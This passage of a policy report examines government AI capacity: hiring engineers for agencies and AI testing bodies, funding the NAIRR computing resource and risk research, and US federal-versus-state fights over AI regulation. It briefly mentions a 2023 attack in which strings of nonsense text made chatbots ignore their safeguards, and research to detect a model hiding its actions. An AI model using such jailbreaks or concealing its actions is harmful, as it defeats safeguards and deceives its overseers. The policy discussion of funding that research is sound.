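Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and OPM sent agencies the first lists of candidates in March, as Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reports. By May only ten recruits had started. Personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and weren't used to hiring from a central list. Scott Kupor, the former venture capitalist who runs OPM, said he was learning that government hiring takes time. By November he had 500 engineers, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).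 That is about twice as many people as Quirarte counted in the Biden drive, but only 3 per cent of the previous year's net loss. (Many of the lost jobs were in general IT, which the Tech Force wasn't designed to replace.)

The two administrations have recruited in similar ways. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, notes that the Biden administration also used Kupor's methods, including job postings shared by several agencies. When agencies hire from shared lists, one round of testing can serve many of them. In July 2026 OPM told agencies to make at least 60 per cent of their outside competitive hires from these lists, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*.

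### The British and European records

Britain set up its AI testing body, UK AISI, outside the usual civil-service terms. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff. In 2025 it advertised jobs paying up to £145,000, and at that level more than half the package was a technical allowance on top of normal civil-service pay. An allowance lets one team pay more without changing the pay scale for everyone else, though it can cause resentment in neighbouring teams. Winter and Bullock report that, under both Conservative and Labour governments, the institute has treated hiring researchers from the leading AI companies as a key measure of its performance.

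The European Commission planned for about 140 people when it created the EU AI Office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 the following year. But the Commission advertised the critical post of lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and still hadn't filled it the next summer, shortly before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission also hired many technology specialists as contract agents, who normally can't stay there for more than six years, so even a fully staffed office will have to keep recruiting.

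### Building a team of 50

Suppose an office wants 50 technical staff and can fill ten posts at a time. Each round takes 101 days, the federal average, and starts when the previous one ends. If nobody left, the office would need five rounds, or about 17 months.

Some people will leave before the last ones arrive. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) found that 21 per cent of staff at the Department of Commerce, where CAISI sits, left during 2025. If a is the yearly share who leave, the share who stay through one round is

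s = (1 − a)^(101/365)

With a at 21 per cent, s is about 0.937. After each round, the team is s times its previous size plus ten, so it grows from 10 to 19, 28, 36, 44 and 51. Reaching 50 takes six rounds, or about 20 months. If every recruit also waits six months for a clearance, it takes 26 months.

The table applies three of GAO's rates for 2025: one for all staff at 11 agencies, one for all staff at Commerce, and one for Commerce employees on probation, most of whom were recently hired or promoted. The last two columns assume that hiring stops once the team has 50 people.

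| Yearly turnover | Months to reach 50 | Hires a year to stay at 50 | Left after one year without hiring | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 7–8 | 43 | 36 |
| 21% | 20 | 10–11 | 40 | 31 |
| 28% | 23 | 14 | 36 | 26 |

A stable office should do better, because 2025 was an unusually bad year, but a team of 50 two-year fellows could do worse. If their start dates were evenly spread, 25 would leave each year, and a two-year hiring freeze would empty the office.

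Meeting OPM's 80-day target would save about four months in building the team. Once the team is in place, avoiding hiring freezes matters more. At 21 per cent turnover, the losses from one year without hiring would take almost seven months to replace, and the new staff would still have to learn the work. The budget is also a limit. Fifty people on $175,000, the middle of the Tech Force range, would cost $8.75 million in salaries, leaving $1.25 million of the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026.

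### What the staff do if AI stays harmless

The government can use technical recruits for work that does not depend on a forecast about dangerous AI. Recruits from Biden's hiring drive worked on shortening Social Security waits, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care. Kupor plans to have Tech Force fellows look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance scheme. GSA, which runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, says its fellows, senior technologists who advise agencies, have been helping to carry out a law on reporting cyberattacks.

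The value of hiring technical experts is easiest to estimate in fraud detection. Suppose ten engineers cost $2.5 million a year, including benefits and equipment, and work on a programme that pays out $10 billion. They would cover their cost by preventing improper payments worth 0.025 per cent of that sum. The calculation also has to include the harm to people wrongly accused of fraud. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters, partly on the basis of automated risk scores, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Critics concerned with present harms would want some of the new experts to check such systems before agencies use them.

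The departures of technical staff in 2025 give some idea of their value. Defense One reports that the departures stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis, slowed the modernisation of tax systems, and put a health programme for postal workers at risk of failure. The government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said there had been no major disruptions "across the board". Both accounts can be true, since delayed projects do less visible damage than failed systems.

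As with model testing, the staff who bring the ordinary benefits may not be the ones safety advocates want. LawAI observes that the Tech Force appears to focus more on modernising old systems than on evaluating advanced models. A department could fill its whole quota with good web developers, so advocates who want model testers should ask for those posts specifically.

### How governments waste their experts

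Experts achieve little if managers consult them only after signing a contract. OPM has tried to prevent this by having Tech Force teams report directly to the head of each agency. That gives them access, but LawAI warns that it could cut them off from the permanent staff, who have to run the systems after the fellows leave. CAISI's marginal role in the June 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's models suggests that technical knowledge alone doesn't bring influence. Giving a named expert the authority to reject software that fails its tests on delivery would help, and it wouldn't create new power over private companies.

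The revolving door between government and developers is a harder problem. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, are helping with the Tech Force, and some are lending managers to lead its teams. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let these managers keep their deferred pay from the companies, which worries ethics experts. The companies have also agreed to consider Tech Force fellows for jobs afterwards, so a fellow may have to evaluate a possible future employer's product.

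The White House reportedly excluded Collin Burns from CAISI because of his industry ties. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove most of the people who understand the newest models. A better approach may be to have appointees sell their holdings in companies building such models, as Hogarth agreed to do. A government could also bar testers from cases involving a recent employer and pay them during a waiting period before they join a developer. Paying five departing testers for six months at an annual salary of $175,000 each would cost about $440,000.

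Governments also dissolve teams they inherit. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a technology office that had helped to build a free tax-filing service, and made the US Digital Service part of Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation. New teams are especially exposed because their staff are often still on probation and have little job protection. GAO found that in 2025, 19 per cent of probationary employees left the 11 agencies it studied, compared with 15 per cent of all staff. More than 50,000 early-career employees had left before OPM launched a campaign to recruit more. Dawn Locke, who directed the GAO study, said it was "a bit difficult to understand the reasoning", according to Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026).

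The cuts may make future recruitment harder. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve government, warned that the cuts may have discouraged top candidates, MeriTalk reports. Kupor denies that the turmoil hurt recruitment. The Tech Force had received 6,000 applications by early February 2026, which supports him on the number of applicants but is weak evidence about whether the best candidates stayed away.

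Some teams survive a change of government. UK AISI kept its role when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. In the United States, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026. As of May, the Corps had taken on no new class since Trump returned to office, so these fellows must have joined before the cuts and stayed through them. The Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs in many agencies, which may have made its fellows harder to remove than a team in a single office.

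Regulation skeptics may object to permanent posts because a new government would inherit experts it can't easily dismiss. A new government is also entitled to change what its experts work on. A law could preserve that freedom but require the government to notify the legislature before closing a technical team and to arrange a handover of the team's software and records.

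## Funding public AI research and computing

A government can also pay for expertise outside its own offices. University researchers find faults in AI systems and train many of the people governments later hire, but few universities can afford the computers that advanced AI work needs. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is meant to fill that gap by giving American researchers shared computing, data and models. Politicians of both parties praise NAIRR, but Congress has given it a small fraction of the money its designers asked for.

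### What a researcher gets

NAIRR combines government-funded supercomputers with computing time, software and model access from companies. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) list Delta, at the University of Illinois, with 400 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and 400 of its less powerful A40s, along with smaller systems at Purdue and in Texas. Microsoft and the cloud company Voltage Park offer computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models. The slides mark some cloud offers as paused. Companies can withdraw their donations when they need the chips for paying customers, so a programme that depends on donations can't promise much in advance.

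Access is free, and Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page describes separate routes for research and teaching. Researchers choose a system and write a request of up to three pages, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They must justify their estimate of the GPU-hours they need (ten GPUs running for 20 hours use 200 GPU-hours). NSF now allocates resources monthly, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from Granted, a grant-advice company.

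By the end of its first year, the pilot had supported about 250 projects in 40 states. NSF says the total had passed 800 by September 2026. Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the end of the first year, which *One Year In*, by the pilot's non-profit partner OpenMined, calls a sign of "massive unmet need". Some of that demand probably does reflect unmet need, but people also request more computing time when it is free.

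### From a task force to an operations centre

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Two years later, a task force of officials, academics and company researchers proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, mostly on computing and data.

NSF began a two-year NAIRR pilot in January 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order a year later, but the pilot kept running (FedScoop, *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR. NSF invited bids that September, and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with a partner in Texas. The new operations centre will run the application website,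 train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. It will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), a writer at the San Diego center. That is $7 million a year, while the task force had expected such a body to need at least $55 million a year.

Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, but NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A later administration could therefore close it without asking Congress. The CREATE AI Act would fix this by requiring NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, the House bill would let NSF charge fees but require it to keep a free tier funded by Congress.

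The House science committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but Congress didn't pass it before the session ended. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsors the bill on CAISI, reintroduced it in March 2025. The committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. Like his other bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The money

For fiscal 2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the Senate committee proposed $30 million. The final law provided $30 million, MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That amount is about 7 per cent of the task force's yearly average.

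NAIRR also has to share in the fortunes of NSF, whose budget the administration has tried to cut by more than half two years running:

| | Requested or proposed | Provided or approved |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, yearly average in the task force's plan | $433 million | – |
| NAIRR, fiscal 2026 | $25 million (House), $30 million (Senate) | $30 million |
| All of NSF, fiscal 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion |
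| All of NSF, fiscal 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7 billion in the House bill |

The figures for the whole agency come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* and the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The administration favours AI over other sciences. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would give AI $655 million, down from a planned $965 million in 2025. This cut of about a third is much smaller than the cut to the agency as a whole. In the same document, NSF promises to take NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage".

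NSF's newest programme offers about $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, each receiving $4 million to $12 million over five years. The federal money will pay for coordination and training, while states, companies and foundations provide the computing, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that regional partners could together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. This may be a good way to stretch a small budget, but a poor state with no large AI company may struggle to find partners.

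### How much computing this is

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Colossus has since grown, and other developers have built larger clusters, so its original size is a modest standard for comparison. An H100 does about three times as much AI work as an A100, so Delta's 400 A100s can do about as much as 126 H100s, or roughly an eight-hundredth of the original Colossus.

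Granted puts the capacity of all the systems in NAIRR at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. If that figure refers to the arithmetic typically used in AI training, it equals about 3,800 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Colossus. That many H100s running all year would provide about 33 million GPU-hours, a third of what researchers requested in the pilot's first year. The real shortage could be larger because the supercomputers also have other users, or smaller because many requests were for slower chips.

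The donations also look small on this scale. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) announces a gift of one million H100 hours, which Colossus would have used in ten hours.

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the $30 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 would buy 15 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,700 H100s all year. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of the base model behind R1. The appropriation could therefore pay for about five such runs, with nothing left for failed experiments, staff or other research.

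NAIRR can't support an independent attempt to build a frontier model, but much useful research doesn't require building one. With a few thousand GPU-hours or less, a team can adapt an open-weight model for hospital records, study what happens inside it, or try to break its safeguards. The team needs no GPUs to evaluate a closed model if the developer provides access. Ten attempts at one of UK AISI's network simulations, each using 100 million tokens, would cost $5,000 at an average price of $5 per million tokens.

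### Who supports NAIRR, and who pays

NAIRR's supporters want it for different reasons. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, wants to stop a few large companies from shaping the future of AI research. Obernolte gave a similar reason, telling the House science committee that, as computing costs rise, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors", Roll Call reported. Both Young and Obernolte also said NAIRR would help make AI safe. The bill's backers include trade associations for technology companies and the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group concerned about advanced AI.

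Spreading research around the country also attracts support. In 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to take AI research beyond the top 100 universities, alongside the CREATE AI Act. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, argued for the university bill in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, saying that the country needed "students from every zip code".

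The claim of bipartisan support is accurate, with qualifications. The Senate bill has two sponsors from each party. In the House, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Agreement on wider access also has limits. At the June 2026 meeting that approved NAIRR with no votes against, the House Science Committee rejected two amendments to an AI education bill. One would have written into law an NSF programme that builds AI research at less well-funded institutions, and the other would have allowed up to eight AI centres at community and technical colleges.

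Few people oppose NAIRR specifically. The main obstacle is general pressure to cut research spending. Members of a science committee can vote for NAIRR without giving up anything else, because other committees decide how much money it gets. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 for a 2027 bill funding NSF and several other agencies that would cut NSF's budget by 20 per cent, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. A budget hawk can approve of shared computing and still think that companies, states or universities should pay for it.

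Spending more on AI can also mean spending less on something else. In January 2026 Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science while telling Congress that total federal research funding would fall the next year. Scientific American (2026) reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. If an AI project replaces a good chemistry project, an assessment of the AI project should count that loss.

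In 2021 two research groups critical of large technology companies, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, warned the task force that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. So far the companies have mostly donated to NAIRR. But students who learn on a donor's cloud may well become its customers, and if NSF later buys that computing, it will be subsidizing the donor. Publicly owned machines would reduce dependence on cloud companies, but not on Nvidia, whose chips most such machines use.

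The pilot's success with donations may have made larger appropriations less likely, since Congress could see hundreds of projects go ahead at little public expense. The Great American AI Act could delay NAIRR further, and CAISI as well, by tying them to the override of state AI laws.

NAIRR is arguably no-regret even counting only its ordinary benefits. The pilot has averaged about 300 projects a year, so $30 million is roughly $100,000 per project. That is a reasonable price for research computing if the typical project is useful, but nobody has measured the projects' value. The figure also excludes computing that companies donated but could have sold.

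### Research on AI risks

Most NSF projects in AI develop the technology or apply it to subjects such as medicine and farming, rather than study its risks. The table lists some of the public programmes aimed more directly at risk.

| Programme | Budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in awards in 2023 | Making AI systems reliably safe |
| UK: Safeguarded AI | £59 million, from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour |
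| UK: Alignment Project | £15 million in 2025, raised to about £27 million in 2026 | Keeping advanced AI under control |
| UK: Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million, from 2024 | Effects on society, including fraud and failures in infrastructure |
| UK: Responsible AI UK | £31 million, from 2023 | AI's use and its social effects |
| EU: TAILOR network | About €12 million, 2020–2024 | Methods for trustworthy AI |
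| EU: AI Office tender | About €9 million in 2025 | Technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose models |

Britain appears to spend far more than the United States on programmes dedicated to risk research, though the budgets cover different periods. The American awards equal about 1 per cent of what NSF planned to spend on AI in fiscal 2025. Companies and foundations contributed to Britain's Alignment Project, and NSF ran its programme jointly with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that worries about AI catastrophe. Total spending is hard to compare because governments also support risk research through general grants. For example, NSF's 2027 request lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness among the subjects it will fund, alongside robotics and new hardware.

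AI safety advocates generally want this money to go to alignment and to tests of dangerous capabilities, because they think a failure there could be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would spend more on studying what happens when people use AI, including how criminals misuse it. Britain funds both kinds of research from separate budgets, so each can begin before the two camps agree. In the table, the two British programmes on controlling advanced AI have a total of about £86 million, and the two on its use and effects have about £40 million. A capability skeptic could reasonably ask for a different split without wanting to cancel either kind of research.

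It is unclear how much of NAIRR's work concerns safety. An NSF award summary reproduced by FindGrants lists safety among the pilot's original purposes, and the early projects included research on the security of language models, as well as permafrost mapping and farm pest identification. NSF's figure of 800 projects isn't broken down by subject. NSF could ask applicants whether their projects concern safety and publish the answers with the number of GPU-hours each group received. GPU-hours matter because 100 small evaluation projects may use less computing than one team training a model.

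### Does public computing speed up AI?

Some AI safety advocates have reason to oppose a programme like NAIRR. If dangerous AI is coming, giving more researchers more computing may speed its arrival, and academics usually publish their methods, so any company can use them. In 2022 Stanford researchers released FlashAttention, which runs a central step in language models faster and with less memory, and developers adopted it widely. A year later another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on human judgements, and companies used that too.

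The usual objection that NAIRR is too small to matter beside what companies spend is convincing for training large models but less so for developing new ideas. NAIRR couldn't train a model that competes with frontier models, but inventing the two Stanford methods didn't require a frontier-sized cluster.

Small amounts of computing accomplish more in safety research than in building frontier models. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that strings of apparently meaningless text could make chatbots ignore their safeguards. The team developed the attack on small open models, and it also worked on commercial ones. Companies have strong reasons to invent faster training methods themselves but less reason to publish attacks on their own products, so public money for research on such attacks is more likely to produce something that wouldn't otherwise exist.

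The balance between safety and capabilities depends on what NSF funds. NSF announced that it is spending $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, on a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientists. NSF's share is two and a half times NAIRR's appropriation for fiscal 2026. Open models help safety researchers, who can examine every part of them, but the project does more to advance capabilities than a grant for testing existing models would. A safety advocate who supports NAIRR might therefore ask NSF to prioritize evaluation and security projects when computing is scarce.

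Capability skeptics have no reason to object that public computing speeds up AI progress. If AI stays harmless, faster progress is a benefit and counts towards the no-regret test. An advocate who argues that NAIRR contributes to progress could therefore win over the skeptics but lose some safety advocates.

### What would be ready in an emergency

Research helps in an emergency only if someone has already done it. A method for detecting that a model is hiding its actions might take three years to develop, and an agency facing another incident like the Hugging Face attack would need it within hours. Risk research is therefore most likely to shorten a later response, provided that it produces usable tools and officials know how to use them. Studies of how criminals use AI could similarly help police and banks know what to look for.

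NAIRR's computing would be slower to help. It is allocated monthly, so a researcher who learns of a serious flaw the day after a deadline has to wait about a month for the next round. Researchers who already have an allocation could start at once if NSF let them use it for something else. The regional hubs' training and coordination, and the many projects that use AI to study other sciences, may be worthwhile but would probably do little to speed up a response.

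A consortium formed during the COVID-19 pandemic offers a faster model for providing research computing. On 22 March 2020, nine days after the United States declared a national emergency, the White House announced that government laboratories, universities and companies would pool their supercomputers for coronavirus research. The consortium eventually supported more than 100 projects. The organisers could move quickly because the machines existed and their operators already knew how to share them.

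NSF could do something similar for AI by reserving a small amount of computing for urgent work, with reviewers who can approve a request within a day. A reserve of 200,000 H100 hours would let investigators run 1,000 chips for more than a week. At $2 an hour, it would cost $400,000 a year, or 1.3 per cent of NAIRR's 2026 appropriation. NSF could release any unused hours to ordinary projects before the end of the year.

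## Whether skeptics back these measures when a decision is due

People who recommend a measure in an essay may still oppose a bill that contains it. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, is a good first test because prominent people with very different views of AI took sides on it. Among the capability skeptics, Gary Marcus supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it because it regulated models instead of products. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of machine learning who fear a catastrophe, supported it. OpenAI, which was trying to build AI more capable than people, opposed it and said the federal government should set such rules.

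Those positions would have been hard to predict from what each of them thought AI could do. A better hypothesis is that opposition depends on whether someone trusts government, whether the measure puts a legal duty on companies, and whether a state or the federal government imposes it. If that is right, officials who fight a state disclosure law can be expected to accept a federal testing office, even if they think AI is enormously powerful. The Trump administration has now taken a position on nearly every measure in the usual package, so its record is a good test of this hypothesis.

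### The Senate vote and the Utah bill

In 2025 Republicans tried to use the president's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

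Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium thought their own states had valuable AI laws and worried about losing popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, said it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk. Maria Cantwell, her Democratic partner in the effort, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. These opponents were concerned with present harms or the rights of states, and their reasons don't depend on any view about catastrophe.

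The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. He and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final votes, as Inside Privacy recounts. After that, senators had little to gain by voting for a provision that was about to fail. Blackburn also said she would object only until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. The vote is good evidence that senators of both parties wouldn't take away the states' powers without putting something in their place, but much weaker evidence of how many of the 99 want AI companies to publish safety plans.

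Republicans in Utah faced that narrower question directly in HB 286. The bill, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have imposed much the same duties as California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill added a requirement for child protection plans, covering chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved it 8–0 on 27 January, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that it would cost the state $105,000 a year, plus $54,800 at the start.

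On 12 February the White House sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but did not identify any objectionable clause. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, White House officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them.

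Something other than the memo may have stopped the bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* places the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside. But two legislative trackers, PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), date the House's decision to 5 February, a week before the memo. The private conversations began around then and could have influenced the decision, or House leaders could have had their own doubts. The bill died on 6 March without a final vote. The Speaker, Mike Schultz, said lawmakers would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns.

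Fiefia opposed the White House and still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Primary voters weigh many issues, so this doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans want AI transparency, but it should reassure legislators elsewhere who fear that such a bill would cost them their seats. Fiefia plans to bring the proposal back in 2027, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

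### The case for one national rule

The White House memo contained almost no reasons, but regulation skeptics have given serious ones elsewhere. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, complained that California's law was contributing to a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave Keith the example of online safety laws that require a company to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He also expects states to define AI products differently, which would leave a company unsure which of its services each law covers.

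Complying with each state's AI law is hardest for small firms. Suppose, hypothetically, that legal review and product changes cost $20,000 per state. Complying in all 50 states would cost $1 million, which Google could easily pay but a company with ten employees couldn't. Schruers warns that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. His group counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

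Regulation skeptics can add that a large state's rules in effect apply to the whole country, because companies would rather build one product than 50, and that voters in Utah have no say in what California decides. They also point out that nobody sees the products that a rule prevents. A state may also be unable to oversee AI companies. HB 286's annual budget would have paid for about one official to read the safety plans of the world's most advanced AI companies.

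These arguments apply better to some laws than others. A small firm has good reason to fear a broad law on automated decisions, such as Colorado's 2024 law, but little to fear from HB 286, which covered only frontier developers. The patchwork problem is smaller when states copy each other, as New York and Illinois did with California's definition of an incident, although their agencies may interpret the same words differently. CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

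Since the Senate vote, the administration has tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some internet funding. The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement saying that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission can cancel state law. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

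Many Republican officials in the states disagree with the White House about this. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the draft Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state laws. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws at all, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Fiefia is willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. An advocate of a single federal law on frontier models could therefore propose it to people like him if it left those subjects to the states.

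### What the administration accepted

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best evidence that an administration hostile to regulation will accept building government capacity. In it, the White House supported NAIRR and technical hiring, asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. It also proposed a centre for companies and government to share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, and told officials to include AI in their plans for responding to cyberattacks. But it recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, and it didn't propose making developers publish safety plans or report incidents.

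Governments can adopt a measure without giving it enough staff or money, as CAISI's small budget shows. WilmerHale's lawyers expect the new Congress to ask what has happened to the information-sharing centre, and how much staff and budget cuts have weakened the cybersecurity agency that is supposed to set it up.

In May 2026 the White House nearly asked for more. A draft order proposed that developers give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. Trump abruptly called off the signing on 21 May, saying he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). A consultant quoted by PPC Land attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from Sacks, who had left the White House by then. On 2 June Trump signed a revised order that cut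 the period to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The shorter version had wide support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, and the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). This episode doesn't entirely fit the hypothesis, since the measure was federal and voluntary and still met resistance. Delays burden companies even without a legal duty, particularly if a company thinks refusing would damage its relations with the government. The government kept the framework for the reviews confidential, and in September a coalition asked Trump to release it in a letter published by ARI (2026).

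Companies committed to even less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have their boards oversee the arrangements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Nobody can enforce the one-page document, which Trump himself called "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

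The companies that signed the Accord had accepted outside auditing, which many skeptics of regulation oppose making a legal requirement. But signatories can choose an undemanding auditor, and companies that never signed have made no promise. If a signatory broke the Accord, its promise might still be used as evidence in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He later said that financial regulators would make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The administration's public case against state laws therefore doesn't rest on doubts about what AI can do. But the new name is weak evidence of what officials privately believe, because it was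 partly meant to improve an unpopular technology's image.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around early February 2027. In Congress, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues report. The members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what happened when an AI system fails or is compromised. That could help Congress react sooner, though a caucus has no legal power to demand answers.

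### When capabilities change minds

In May 2026, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) in the New York Times. They argued that AI had become powerful enough to endanger national security and that an unprepared government would be overwhelmed. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they recommended tighter export controls on chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models.

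Compulsory audits are a legal duty on companies. Ball supported them even though he had opposed SB 1047, which contained such a duty, so people who worry about government do not always reject legal duties. However, he was asking for federal action, and he and Buchanan based their appeal on how capable AI already was. They wrote that it was "not hype" to rank AI among the most significant technologies in history, so a capability skeptic would have little reason to accept their argument.

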